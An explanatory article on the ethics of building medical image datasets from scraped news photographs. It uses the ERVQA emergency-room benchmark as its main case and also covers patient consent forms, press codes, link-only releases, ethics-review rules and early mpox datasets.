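# Medical image datasets built from news sites and search engines: consent, copyright and privacy

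## What is a medical image dataset built from news photographs?

A medical image dataset is a collection of pictures of patients, body parts or hospital settings, usually with written labels, that researchers use to build or test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most such pictures come from hospitals and medical archives, but some come from the open web. To collect these, researchers type a phrase into a search engine, save the photographs it returns, many of them from news articles, and label them. Collecting material from websites in bulk, by program or by hand, without an arrangement with the site is called scraping.

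A hospital normally deals with consent, copyright and privacy before researchers see any pictures from its archive, but scraping leaves these questions open. The dataset subjects, who are the patients, relatives, bystanders and staff in the pictures, seldom know that they are in a dataset. The copyright usually belongs to someone else, the rights holder, who may be a photographer, a picture agency or a publisher. Someone can also trace a news photograph back to its story, which may name the patient. Dataset makers often reply that the pictures were already public and that they will remove any picture on request.

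*ERVQA* (Emergency Room Visual Question Answering) is a small, easy-to-follow example of the whole practice. Ray, Gupta and colleagues (2024) collected a few hundred photographs of hospital scenes through Google Images to test whether AI models could make sense of them. The team, from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur and three Indian medical institutions, described its method in enough detail that an outsider can retrace most of the steps.

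### Training, testing and question answering

Researchers use datasets to train models and to test them. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's outputs come close to the labels. In testing, researchers score a finished model's answers on examples that it did not meet in training, without changing the model. Because a model can memorise its training examples, dataset makers usually keep the two sets separate. SLAKE, a collection of questions about scans, is typical. Its English part covers 642 radiology images, and *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models* (2025) gives the official split as about 4,920 questions for training, 1,050 for validation (checking progress during training) and 1,060 for testing.

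ERVQA is a benchmark, a dataset meant for testing. Once a benchmark's pictures, questions and answers are public, anyone can also train on them, and Ray and colleagues recommend theirs for improving models as well as evaluating them. They also tuned a small model, BLIP-2, to recognise eight types of error in other models' answers, using pictures as well as text, so that they could count mistakes automatically. Whether a dataset is used for testing or training may not matter much for the people in the photographs, because in both cases somebody has copied the picture, stored it and written down what it seems to show about them.

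In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and answers a written question about it. The VQA dataset, which established the task, has 265,016 photographs and abstract scenes, with an average of 5.4 questions per image and ten reference answers per question. Medical versions followed, mostly with scans or microscope slides and very short answers. PathVQA, which draws on pathology textbooks and a digital library, has answers averaging 2.5 words. Ray and colleagues wanted replies that would be useful on a ward, and their reference answers are nearly 22 words long.

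### Scans, close-ups and whole scenes

The type of image in a dataset affects how easily a patient can be identified. An X-ray or a microscope slide shows the inside of a body, and once the hospital has removed the name and number from the file, a stranger would have trouble telling whose it was. A close-up of a skin lesion, such as those in the mpox datasets that several groups built partly from websites, shows the outside of the body, but often only a patch of it. A photograph of a whole scene shows the patient's face, the relatives by the bed, the nurse, the equipment and sometimes the sign on the wall.

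The makers of a scene dataset also cannot easily avoid this problem by cropping or blurring the images. Ray and colleagues' sample questions include whether a patient has shown any signs of consciousness, whether an intravenous line is in place, and whether everyone in the room is following the rules on protective equipment. Hiding the patient's face would remove much of the evidence on consciousness. The reference answer to the question about protective equipment amounts to a judgement on how particular, real staff members were doing their jobs.

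The labels therefore add information that the newspaper did not print. One sample question asks if the patient is critical, and the answer given is yes, because the patient appears to be in an emergency room with several healthcare workers. A second annotator objected that a crowd around the bed does not prove a critical condition. Ray and colleagues rightly present the exchange as honest disagreement over what counts as a relevant answer, but it also shows doctors guessing about the health of a real person they never examined.

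### Why hospital pictures are scarce

Ray and colleagues say they used news photographs because few datasets contain pictures of patients and hospital surroundings, although there are plenty of question sets for radiology and pathology. Such pictures, they write, are hard to acquire and publish. They attribute the general shortage of good medical training data to its confidentiality.

In other projects, access is restricted even to ordinary scans, which hospitals make and file by the thousand. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* uses breast X-rays from OPTIMAM, a British database whose ethical approval rules out public release. Researchers must apply, pass a review by a data access committee and sign a data sharing agreement, which takes between 2 and 12 weeks. *Mammogram Analysis with YOLO Models on an Affordable Embedded System*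 uses breast X-rays from two Thai cancer hospitals, which do not release them publicly because of patient privacy and their own data rules. Accredited researchers can request de-identified material and typically get a reply within 90 working days (over four months).

Waiting for access to an existing medical image archive is inconvenient but hardly prohibitive. Photographs of emergency rooms are harder to get. A hospital takes and keeps X-rays because patients need them, but it has no comparable reason to photograph the whole room while a stroke patient arrives. Journalists take most of these pictures, so a researcher who wants hospital scenes quickly and cheaply ends up using news sites. Taking new photographs in a hospital would require the agreement of the hospital and the patients, and would be slow.

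### From twenty searches to 4,355 questions

Ray and colleagues searched Google Images for 20 phrases, including "injury in hospital", "paralysis patient in hospital" and "stroke patient in hospital", and scraped the top 50 results for each, giving at most 1,000 pictures. They kept only pictures that came from a publicly available source, had no watermark and showed a real situation, which excluded stock photographs. Each picture also had to show a patient, a healthcare worker or medical apparatus.

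The filters make sense for a benchmark, but two of them work against the people whom the pictures concern. A watermark is one of the few signs on a photograph that somebody owns it, so removing watermarked pictures leaves those whose ownership is less obvious, though their owners have the same rights. Excluding stock photographs has a similar effect on patients. The "patient" in a stock picture is usually a model who has agreed to pose, often with a signed release, so the remaining pictures show people who were really ill or injured when they were photographed. Requiring a public source ensures that the researchers could get the picture, but doesn't establish what they were allowed to do with it.

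The paper's account of its method says the team had 266 images to annotate after removing duplicates, but its table of statistics and the text beside it give 367. Ray and colleagues do not explain the difference. The statistics seem to be based on the larger number, because the table's average of 11.86 questions per image fits 367 images (4,355 divided by 367), while 266 would give an average above 16. The version published in November 2024, in the proceedings of the conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, has the same two figures. The summary of *ERVQA* on the website of Somak Aditya, one of the team, gives the size of the dataset as 790 triplets of image, question and answer, which matches neither of the totals in the paper.

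The dataset is so small that a difference of about a hundred pictures is more than a quarter of the larger total. It is unclear from the paper whether the extra pictures went through the same searches and filters.

Medically trained annotators with hospital experience then wrote 325 question-answer pairs by hand. Their instructions were to write questions that required medical knowledge, could be answered from the picture, and referred to specific features in it. The other 772 pairs, about 70% of the total, began as drafts by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could take images as input. The team gave GPT-4V the same instructions and had it produce five pairs per image. Specialists then removed invalid questions and corrected the answers to the rest. At five drafts per image, the team must have sent at least 155 photographs to OpenAI to get 772 pairs, and probably sent more, since the specialists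 will have rejected some drafts.

That made 1,097 pairs. The team then had GPT-4V paraphrase each question up to four times, and medical experts checked that every new version kept the original meaning and answer. This raised the total to 4,355. Ray and colleagues describe these as 4,355 distinct triplets, but many differ only in wording. The dataset holds about a thousand different questions, each in roughly four versions, on a few hundred photographs.

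Two experts then checked whether the answers in a random sample of 200 entries were relevant, clear and harmless. Both judged the answer relevant in 86 per cent of cases, clear in 80 per cent and harmless in 80 per cent. They judged harmlessness by what might happen if a hospital acted on the answer, and did not consider whether the dataset might harm the people in it.

For a study of errors, Ray and colleagues sent a sample of 200 questions, with their pictures, to one model from OpenAI and one from Google. They got answers for 186 images and attributed the shortfall to the companies' policies on medical images. So some photographs that had passed all four of the dataset's filters were too sensitive for the commercial services. They then ran the full benchmark on both companies' models and on five open models that researchers can run on their own machines. All seven models date from 2024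 or earlier, and their scores are of historical interest only. Ray and colleagues do not discuss what OpenAI or Google were allowed to do with the pictures they received.

### The ethics statement

The paper ends with an ethics statement of four short paragraphs, the only place where Ray and colleagues treat the origin of the photographs as more than a technical matter. The statement first covers the annotators, whose social, ethical and medical biases may have affected the questions, and then the photographs.

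The team writes that all the images came from Google Images results, "sourced from various news articles and similar publications". This is usefully candid, since many dataset papers are vaguer. It also means the team knew it was handling press photographs, whose owners make a living by licensing them.

Ray and colleagues claim no ownership of the images, only of the annotations. This disclaimer is not permission to use the images, since it does not identify their owners or show that they agreed. The team also states that, to the best of its knowledge, the articles were free of paywalls, but free access to an article does not include the right to reuse its photographs.

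The dataset's creators state that, apart from the visual information in the images, they have provided nothing that would identify patients, doctors, nurses or hospitals, and that they used no real medical records. That is a large exception, because visual information is the main thing that identifies a person in a photograph. The links also make the assurance doubtful, since anyone who has the web address of a news photograph knows at least which site it came from, and may be able to find the article and caption with a short search.

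The statement contains two accounts of how those links will be shared. In the first, the image addresses are in the dataset files for downloading. In the second, two sentences later, the team plans to make the links available on request once the dataset is public, "to ensure safe and responsible usage". A request procedure protects nobody if the links are in files that anyone can download. If the links are available only on request, someone on the team has to decide who gets them, and the statement includes no criteria. Perhaps the team meant to publish the questions openly and send the files with the links to people who asked. But according to an appendix to the same paper, the datasets will be publicly available in an online repository, with no mention of a request. The wording is unchanged in the published version.

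The statement's last promise about the pictures is an opt-out, meaning that the makers use a picture unless someone objects. Ray and colleagues write that they "shall also provide" one for people who want data points censored or removed. The statement gives no contact address or deadline for a reply, and it does not specify whether the offer is for patients, photographers or both. The project summary on Aditya's site has no removal procedure either. A more basic problem is that an opt-out helps only people who know their pictures are in the dataset, and nothing in the paper suggests that the team tried to tell anyone.

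The paper does not mention consent from the people shown or review by an ethics committee, the body that examines research on people (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB). A committee may still have reviewed the project, but medical journals expect a paper to state whether one did.

### Links in place of pictures

Ray and colleagues follow a common pattern, link-only release, by offering web addresses instead of image files. The makers of such a dataset publish the addresses with the labels, and users download the pictures themselves. The best-known user of this approach is LAION, a non-profit organisation that has published links to billions of images for training AI. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". LAION tells people who ask it to delete a picture that the dataset contains no pictures, so there is nothing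 to remove, but it has a separate form for requests about personal data.

The argument has some merit, since a list of links does not contain the photographs themselves. If a newspaper takes a picture down, the link stops working and new users of the list cannot download it. But the makers of a link-only dataset have usually copied the pictures at some point. LAION downloaded its images to measure how well each one matched the text beside it, then discarded them. For ERVQA, both annotators and commercial models needed access to the pictures. The ERVQA paper also reprints several photographs of patients and staff in its figures, and these will remain there even if the links stop working.

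Releasing only links to images also makes licensing confusing. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, the user adamhrv complained in *Suggestion* about a LAION dataset offered under a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence that lets others reuse a work on set terms. The licence covered only the list of links, but researchers could easily think it covered the photographs, which belonged to other people and came with varying conditions.

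Dataset makers can avoid this confusion without much trouble, at least when they choose pictures whose terms they know. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), a benchmark of unusual anatomy, gives a link to the original source and the licence for every image. Its makers also thank a radiologist in South Carolina in the acknowledgements for allowing them to use pictures of a horseshoe kidney. Ray and colleagues promise links to the original sources but do not mention licences.

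### Three permissions

Arguments over scraped pictures are often confused because people use "permission" for three separate things: a patient agreeing to appear in a dataset, a rights holder agreeing to the copying of the photograph, and an ethics committee agreeing that a study may go ahead. Each is given for different reasons, and a project that has one may still lack the others.

The clearest cases in which the rights holder gave permission but the person pictured did not come from face recognition. MegaFace was a large collection of photographs of people, many of whom did not know they were in it. According to Open Future's *AI Commons report* (2023), its use did not appear to break the terms of the photographs' Creative Commons licences, yet it became a standard example of a privacy violation. IBM faced the same objection when it gathered links to a million photographs on the photo-sharing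 site Flickr, many or all of them under such licences. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences, wrote in its March 2019 statement *Use and Fair Use* that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" or to settle the ethics of AI research. This admission carries some weight because the organisation might have been expected to defend its own licences as sufficient.

An ethics committee can likewise allow a study to use patients' data without their consent. The brain scans in *A Central-Vein-Sign-Aware Deep-Learning Pipeline for Lesion Detection and Automated CVS Assessment* came from patients at a hospital in Lucerne between 2018 and 2025. In November 2025 a Swiss ethics committee approved their reuse without consent, under an article of Swiss law that allows this for existing health data. Such a decision is called a waiver of consent, and it means that an independent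 body reviewed the particular study and decided it could proceed without asking the patients.

Patients who are happy for their pictures to be in a dataset still cannot license photographs that belong to a news agency. Other patients may not want to be in a dataset, even if they agreed to appear in a newspaper.

Part of the confusion comes from the method's origins in computer vision. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, point out that medicine and psychology have used informed consent for decades, including for photographs, while computer vision developed using pictures from the web. They list six well-known image collections, the largest with more than 300 million pictures, and report that none of the images in any of them were obtained with consent. They also object to the habit of treating a Creative Commons licence as consent from the person photographed. A computer vision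 researcher could scrape 1,000 hospital photographs without thinking it unusual, whereas a hospital doctor who wanted to photograph the same patients for a study would expect to need their consent or a committee's waiver. The ERVQA team included both computer scientists and doctors, and its paper reports none of the three permissions.

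## Did the patients in published photographs agree to this use?

A patient in a scraped photograph may well have agreed to something, such as an operation, a picture for the medical file, a journal article or a newspaper interview. Doctors, editors and reporters each ask for consent to their own use of a picture, and their rules differ widely. For most news photographs, an outsider cannot tell whether the patient agreed to anything.

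### From the clinic to the journal

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, says in *Making and using visual and audio recordings of patients* that consent to an X-ray, an ultrasound scan or an endoscopy includes consent to making the images. The GMC's list of such images does not include ordinary photographs of a face or a wound. A photograph made for the patient's care is part of the medical record, and the doctor usually needs consent to disclose it if it could identify the patient. For pictures intended for teaching or research, the GMC tells doctors to ask first and to explain what the picture is for and how long they will keep it.

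The GMC also forbids doctors to use a picture outside "the scope of the original consent" without asking the patient again, apart from exceptions such as a court order. A patient who agrees to a photograph for their medical file has not agreed to its appearing in a textbook or on the web. In 2022, the artist known as Lapine found her own clinical photographs among LAION's images. The GMC's rules bind doctors but not a computer scientist who later comes across the picture.

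Journals ask for separate consent for publication. *Protection of Research Participants*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires that an identifiable patient see the manuscript, agree in writing and be told whether the material may appear on the internet. Consent is still needed when the patient's eyes are covered in a photograph, because the committee considers that inadequate protection.

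Patients who sign BMJ's *Patient consent form* (2019), from the publisher of the *British Medical Journal*, confirm that they have seen the picture and read the article. They accept that somebody may recognise them even without a name, and that the article may circulate worldwide, feature in press releases and appear on other websites. They can withdraw consent until the article goes to press, but not afterwards. BMJ's *Consent for publication* (2021) tells authors to explain that other people may reuse and republish the material.

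Clinicians often don't meet this standard. *Publishing Identifiable Patient Photographs in Scientific Journals* (Roguljić, Šimunović and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies of the subject. According to *Health sciences librarians' awareness and incorporation of informed consent standards* (McClung, Stark and colleagues, 2026), the review concluded that clinicians had not handled consent properly in 95% of the studies. Many clinicians thought spoken consent was enough, and some saw nothing wrong with publishing without any consent.

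### Journal photographs in Google Images

Google Images, where the ERVQA team searched for its pictures, also indexes photographs from medical journals. For *Open Availability of Patient Medical Photographs in Google Images Search Results* (2018), Marshall, Brunger and colleagues took 94 articles from 2008 to 2015 that contained photographs of transgender patients. They searched Google Images for each article's full title in quotation marks and compared the results with the article's pictures. They used a browser that hides the user's location and history so that Google could not tailor the results.

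The team found 123 of the 605 photographs, and these came from 35 of the 94 articles (37%). Nearly half of the 605 showed genitals. Only seven articles mentioned written consent to publish images, although the team did not ask the other articles' authors whether they had obtained it.

Marshall, Bhattacharjee and colleagues then repeated the exercise on case reports, which are published accounts of individual patients. Their 2024 study, *Finding Medical Photographs of Patients Online*, used a random sample of 585 of the 23,589 case reports that PubMed listed for the year to June 2018. Of the 585, 186 contained photographs of patients, 598 in total. In a 2022 search, the team found at least one photograph from 142 of these reports. Those 142 are 76.3% of the reports with photographs, which is the figure later writers quote, and 24% of the full sample.

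The difference has already caused confusion. *Patient Photographs and Google Images* (Bhattacharjee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2024), a teaching case by some of the same researchers, applies the 76.3% to "the publications" in a random sample, without adding that the figure covers only reports with photographs. It also gives 37% as the share of case reports that contain patient photographs, which seems to be the 2018 result for something else. Its estimate that 15,648 patients were affected among the case reports of 2023 is still about right, since the proportions in the random sample would give roughly 16,600.

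Paywalls kept patients' photographs out of Google Images less often than patients might expect. Google Images had a photograph from 66 of the 102 paywalled reports (65%) and from 76 of the 83 that were free to read (92%). Marshall and colleagues also report that the odds of a photograph appearing there were highest for articles posted on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the sites reliably.

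The 76.3% figure is less alarming than it can sound, because a quarter of the photographs showed the inside of the body and the team judged that only 65 of the 598 (10.9%) could identify the patient. The researchers also searched by title, which showed that Google had indexed the pictures, but they did not test whether a phrase like "paralysis patient in hospital" would bring one up.

It is harder to establish what the patients knew. Marshall and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 consent forms covering 132 journals. Ten of the forms mentioned an audience beyond the journal's own website, and three mentioned the journal's or publisher's social media. Some authors now ask for broader consent. The patient described in *Cutaneous Metastasis in Patient With Relapse Case of Primary Testicular Lymphoma*, by Mathur, Paudel and colleagues, agreed to publication on the understanding that the material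 might be "publicly available and discoverable via search engines".

### Does consent to publication cover AI training?

Whether patients in published photographs agreed to this use is unsettled. *Informed consent and ethical considerations in AI for dentistry and medicine* (Allende, Ehsani and colleagues, 2026) describes the role of consent in developing AI models as unclear. But McClung and colleagues hold that consent for one purpose does not transfer to another, and they cite a recommendation that patients should agree explicitly if their pictures will be used to develop AI.

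The wording of consent forms can support either answer. A patient who signs BMJ's form accepts that the article may appear, whole or in part, in other "publications and products" from BMJ or other publishers, in any format they use now or in future. This most naturally means that the patient agreed to the reprinting of an article they had read, with the picture beside the text, and the form does not mention AI. But a publisher could argue that a dataset is one of those products. *Progressive quadriparesis in a young woman*, a case report on a spinal condition, prints a looser consent that allows use in "presentations, medical education, or research". Testing an AI model is research, so that patient has arguably agreed to the use of their images in a benchmark, though they probably didn't have one in mind.

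AI developers tend to seek permission from whoever controls the material. Taylor & Francis, Wiley and Oxford University Press have sold AI companies the right to train on their publications, according to the University of Edinburgh's library, which adds that publishers who own the copyright do not need their authors' consent. Cambridge University Press asked its authors anyway, but asking authors still leaves out the patients in the photographs.

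*From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) presents a training set built from journal figures. Each record carries the source article's licence and a note on how far the makers checked the rights in the figure. This documents copyright carefully, but an article's licence does not show what the patient signed. *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) describes a model trained on cases from Radiopaedia and discussions on Figure 1, two sites where clinicians share cases. An ethics committee approved the part of the study in which clinicians evaluated the model. The researchers have already trained the model but are still settling permission to use the material with the two platforms, and they have withheld an example case from the paper in the meantime.

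### Permission in the newsroom

The news photographs that fill ERVQA come with much less documentation of consent than case reports, which have consent forms that one can read. Many British newspapers follow a code that the Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026) writes and the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces. Its clause on hospitals requires journalists to identify themselves and get the hospital's permission, from "a responsible executive", before entering non-public areas. A general clause on privacy covers the patient's consent, and rules out photographing people without it where they can reasonably expect privacy. Both clauses allow exceptions if the publisher can show a public interest, so a photograph can comply with the code even if the patient never agreed to it.

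The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *Codebook* (2026) describes two rulings by the Press Complaints Commission, IPSO's predecessor, on photographs of hospital patients. In the first, a journalist photographed a victim of a terrorist bomb at Canary Wharf in London, accompanied by a relative and by someone who the journalist believed had cleared it with staff. The commission found a breach because no responsible executive had given permission. In the second, the parents of a comatose woman invited a photographer to her bedside to show what her attacker had done, because they thought his sentence was too light. The hospital trust complained that nobody had asked its permission, but the commission sided with the newspaper because readers could compare her injuries with the sentence. That reasoning justifies using the picture in that story, but not in a researcher's study of consciousness.

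The GMC expects doctors who help with filming to make sure that the patient has consented, usually in writing, even if nobody could recognise the patient. They should also check that patients understand they may be unable to stop later use of a broadcast recording. Patients who want limits should get them in writing from the programme maker before recording begins, though few people in hospital are in a position to negotiate with a television company.

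Later users of a press picture mostly trust that the patient consented. Even BMJ, which requires written consent for any other photograph that might identify a patient, relies on picture agencies and their photographers to have obtained permission for the pictures they supply (*Patient consent and confidentiality*). It also avoids pictures of people who seem unable to consent. A team that saves pictures from a search page has no commercial supplier to rely on, and Ray and colleagues excluded stock photographs, whose models have usually signed releases. The British code also binds only the publishers that have joined IPSO, while Google Images returns pictures from anywhere.

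### Patients who could not agree, or could hardly refuse

An emergency room benchmark needs pictures of very ill people, who are the least able to consent. For adults who lack the capacity to decide, the GMC allows a recording for public media only if it is necessary and benefits the patient or is in their best interests, and allows disclosure only if the public interest justifies it. BMJ holds that usually nobody can consent to publication on such a patient's behalf, and it normally anonymises or rejects the material. So a medical journal would probably reject some of the photographs that best suit a benchmark, at least as case-report illustrations.

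Children depend on a parent to consent for them. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee requires the consent of a parent or similarly responsible adult before journalists photograph a child under 16 on issues involving the child's welfare. BMJ asks authors to consider whether a young child might later regret publication, even if the parents agree. For teaching and research pictures, the GMC wants doctors to give maturing children the chance to withdraw a parent's consent, where practicable. A dataset maker who does not know the child's name cannot do this. In Marshall and colleagues' random sample, 176 of the 598 photographs showed patients under 18, and at least one scraped dataset consists of the faces of autistic children.

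In an emergency, photographers often have no time to ask for consent. A *Derby Telegraph* employee passing a road accident photographed an injured 11-year-old lying on the pavement before the ambulance came, and the paper published the picture with her face pixelated. According to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, IPSO still found a breach because the paper had not established who the girl was or whether her parents knew. Publishing without consent can be easier to justify during an outbreak, because protecting public health is one of the public interests that can override the code's privacy clause. That exception makes sense while readers need to know what a disease looks like, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a patient's face in a dataset years later.

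Poor patients may be able to consent but feel unable to refuse. McClung and colleagues describe patients who think they must accept photography to get treatment or the best care. They write that this pressure grows where resources are scarce or the doctor and patient do not share a language. Their subject is photographs taken by clinicians, but a patient in an African clinic probably feels something similar when staff bring a foreign news photographer to the bed. The patient is also unlikely to see the newspaper, let alone a dataset made from it.

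Surveys suggest that patients often get poor explanations even when the photographer isn't foreign. In *Clinical Photography in Dermatology*, a survey at a hospital in Tamil Nadu, India, 162 of 300 patients said that nobody had explained the purpose of clinical photographs. *Patients' perspectives on smartphone-based clinical photography in resource-constrained settings* reports that about 74% of patients thought doctors needed consent to photograph them with a smartphone.

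Researchers studying the same diseases can protect patients better. *Ambiguities in cutaneous leishmaniasis classification and the need for consensus* used photographs of patients in Ethiopia with a parasitic skin disease. The patients agreed to have their lesions photographed and their data shared on condition that nobody could identify them. The team cropped or blurred the pictures and showed them to specialists through a protected server. A press photograph of a patient with the same disease would come with no such condition and might well show the patient's face.

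### The argument that the picture was already public

A defender of scraping can accept all this and still argue that a published picture is free to use. Thousands of newspaper readers have already seen it and anyone can find it through Google, so a benchmark that a few research teams download exposes the patient to almost nobody new. The press code also takes account of how far material is already in the public domain. Even Marshall and colleagues, who worry about the spread of patient photographs, needed no ethics approval for their study because their data came from published articles.

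The defender can add that the research may help other patients, since a model that understands a hospital ward might one day notice someone in trouble. Asking for consent may also be hopeless, because captions often omit names and some of the patients will have died. Medicine accepts similar reasoning elsewhere. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) records that hospital ethics committees waived individual consent for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two standard collections of chest X-rays. The *Informed Consent Policy* of the medical publisher AME allows a report without explicit consent if the report is of great importance, consent would be unusually difficult to obtain, and a reasonable person would be unlikely to object.

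The best-known reply is the theory of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Nissenbaum argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that a flow of information breaches privacy when it breaks those norms. A description of a flow covers who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. For example, a doctor could betray a patient by telling the patient's employer what the patient said during an appointment. On this view, knowing that a picture is "public" is not enough to decide what people may do with it.

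When a research team adds a news photograph to a dataset, only the person shown stays the same. The photograph now comes from the research team instead of a newspaper, and it goes to model developers instead of news readers. Questions and answers about the patient's condition replace the story. The photograph was originally used to illustrate an event, but the new terms allow copying for any technical purpose, with no end date.

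Some evidence suggests that patients and publishers think this way. Roguljić and colleagues cite a study in which emergency patients were more willing to see their photographs in medical publications than on websites, although many medical journals are also published online. In 2018 a BMJ journal withdrew a case report after British tabloids published its graphic photographs, which were already public. Bhattacharjee and colleagues include the episode on their reading list.

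Under Nissenbaum's theory, a flow of information that breaks the old norms can still be right if it serves important values better, so the medical benefit counts. For de-identified X-rays in a large archive, the benefit is considerable and the risk to each patient is low. The benefit of ERVQA is much smaller, since it is a few hundred pictures for testing models that are now out of date. Its pictures also include the patients' faces.

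The claim that consent is impracticable also depends on scale. Nobody could write to everyone in LAION's billions of images, but a team with at most 367 photographs could have asked the publishers what the patients had agreed to and dropped any photograph for which it got no answer.

Researchers can check AME's last condition, that a reasonable person would be unlikely to object, by asking people. HealthDay's *Survey assesses perspectives on patient image use in dermatology* (2024) reports that a team at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York surveyed 1,316 American adults about clinical images. The results give defenders of scraping some support, because 54.6% were comfortable with the use of their images to train AI, compared with 45.3% for publication in a journal. But only 21.1% were comfortable with the use of images that could identify them, compared with 84.9% for images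 that could not, and 97.7% wanted to be asked first.

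## When does scraping pictures of patients need ethics approval?

Most studies that ethics committees review involve meeting people, for example to interview them or test a drug on them. Scraping photographs involves no such contact, so a committee first has to decide whether the project counts as research on people. American rules generally allow such a project without consent if the pictures are public, while international and Indian guidelines are stricter. When mpox (then called monkeypox) spread around the world in 2022, several teams scraped similar photographs of patients, and their papers handle ethics review very differently.

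### The American rules, in order

The main US regulation on research with people is the Common Rule. Most of the current version dates from January 2017, according to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online edition of the text. The rule governs research that federal agencies support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*, though many American universities apply it to all their studies. It does not bind a team in India or Bangladesh without American funding, but its steps are useful for thinking about any scraped dataset.

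A committee first asks whether the project is research. The University of Kentucky's *exempt review* guidance defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and says reviewers should consider the intent behind the project. ERVQA clearly qualifies, since its makers published it so that others could compare models. A lecturer who saves the same photographs for a class probably isn't doing research.

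The committee then asks whether the research has human subjects. GPO (2020), the Government Publishing Office's edition of the regulations, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information". Scrapers don't intervene or interact with patients, but under the second part of the definition they can still have human subjects. The word "generates" fits annotated datasets because annotators write down new claims about a patient's health. The definition excludes patients who have died, and a set of emergency room photographs probably includes some.

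Under the federal rules reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. It is also private if someone gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, like a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out who the person is.

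A patient in an emergency room can reasonably expect not to be photographed, but a patient who invites a newspaper photographer to the bedside cannot expect the picture to stay private. To judge whether a patient could expect privacy, an ethics committee would have to know how each photograph came to be taken, and a team that saved it from a search page seldom knows.

In practice, an exemption usually makes that question irrelevant. Under the text published by the Social Security Administration, researchers do not need consent to reuse identifiable private information if it is publicly available. The exemption applies however the information became public, so it covers pictures taken without permission as well as those for which patients posed. The rule doesn't define "publicly available". ERVQA's photographs came from open web pages, so an American ethics committee would probably have exempted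 the project without asking what the patients had agreed to.

A separate exemption covers researchers who record information in a form that does not readily identify anyone, and who do not contact the people concerned or try to re-identify them. This exemption protects patients better because it depends on what the researcher does with the material. According to Marshall University's *Guide For Coded Private Information or Biological Specimens*, it does not apply if researchers take identifiable information from existing records and store it under a code. A dataset that stores the web address of each news photograph would arguably not qualify for the same reason, since the address leads back to the story.

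Someone still has to decide whether a project is exempt. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the rule for the US health department, recommends that researchers not make this decision about their own work.

Without an exemption, a committee must review the study, and the researchers need consent unless the committee waives it. The Common Rule sets five conditions for a general waiver. The study must carry no more than minimal risk, the kind people meet in daily life or at a routine check-up. The researchers must be unable to practicably do the study without the waiver, and unable to practicably do it without identifiable information. The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and where appropriate the researchers must tell the subjects about the study afterwards. The ERVQA team might have been able to show that it needed identifiable images, because some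 of the dataset's questions depend on the patient's face. It would have struggled to show that it needed the waiver, since it had only a few hundred photographs to seek consent for.

### International and Indian guidelines

The current health research guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), published in 2016, may exempt a study of public data from review, but only if the researchers anonymise or code anything that could identify people. Pictures that show a recognisable face do not meet that condition. When a study does need review, the committee may waive consent if the research would not be feasible without the waiver, has important social value, and poses no more than minimal risk.

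Unlike the Common Rule, CIOMS also has a guideline on data from the internet. Under it, researchers who collect data about people from public websites without interacting with them should at least get the website owner's permission, post a notice of the research and follow the site's terms of use. They should also offer an opt-out, and people must know it exists. Ray and colleagues report none of these steps except a promise to let people opt out.

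ERVQA comes from researchers in India, where the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) issued national guidelines in 2017. Under these, a committee may exempt some research from review if it poses less than minimal risk and has no linked identifiers. The guidelines' example involving public data is a systematic review or meta-analysis, which combines published results. A new collection of patients' faces with links to the original articles is very different. But the guidelines also say a committee may waive consent for research on data in the public domain.

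The ERVQA team should probably have sent its plan to an ethics committee, which might well have waived consent. Review would still have been worthwhile, because the committee could have asked the team to leave out the faces of unconscious patients or provide a contact address for removal requests.

### The first mpox datasets

Mpox causes a rash that doctors can confuse with chickenpox or measles. A laboratory test can tell them apart, but many clinics did not have one in 2022, and several teams hoped a model could recognise the rash from a phone photograph. They had no public collection of mpox pictures to train it on.

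*Monkeypox Image Data Collection* (Ahsan, Uddin and Luna, June 2022) describes a dataset of 161 pictures taken from websites, newspapers and online portals: 43 of mpox, 47 of chickenpox, 17 of measles and 54 of normal skin. The team enlarged it to about 1,905 pictures by augmentation, in which software makes altered copies of each picture, for example by rotating it. This gives a model more varied examples but adds no patients. The short paper does not mention consent or an ethics committee.

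Ahsan and colleagues modelled their mpox dataset on a collection of COVID-19 images that Joseph Cohen had started in 2020. Vega, Schneider and Satagopam (2023) write in *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* that other researchers had criticised Cohen's collection over labelling, bias and patient consent. Cohen later obtained approval for a protocol from the University of Montreal's ethics committee. Ahsan and colleagues collected pictures the same way but did not report such a protocol.

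A second group, in Bangladesh, released the Monkeypox Skin Lesion Dataset (MSLD) a few weeks later. *Monkeypox Skin Lesion Detection Using Deep Learning Models* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes 228 pictures of 162 patients, which the group collected by hand from case reports, news portals and other websites. The pictures show faces, necks, hands, arms and legs. The paper mentions privacy as one of the obstacles to a public mpox dataset, but it does not explain how the group handled privacy in MSLD, and it has no ethics statement.

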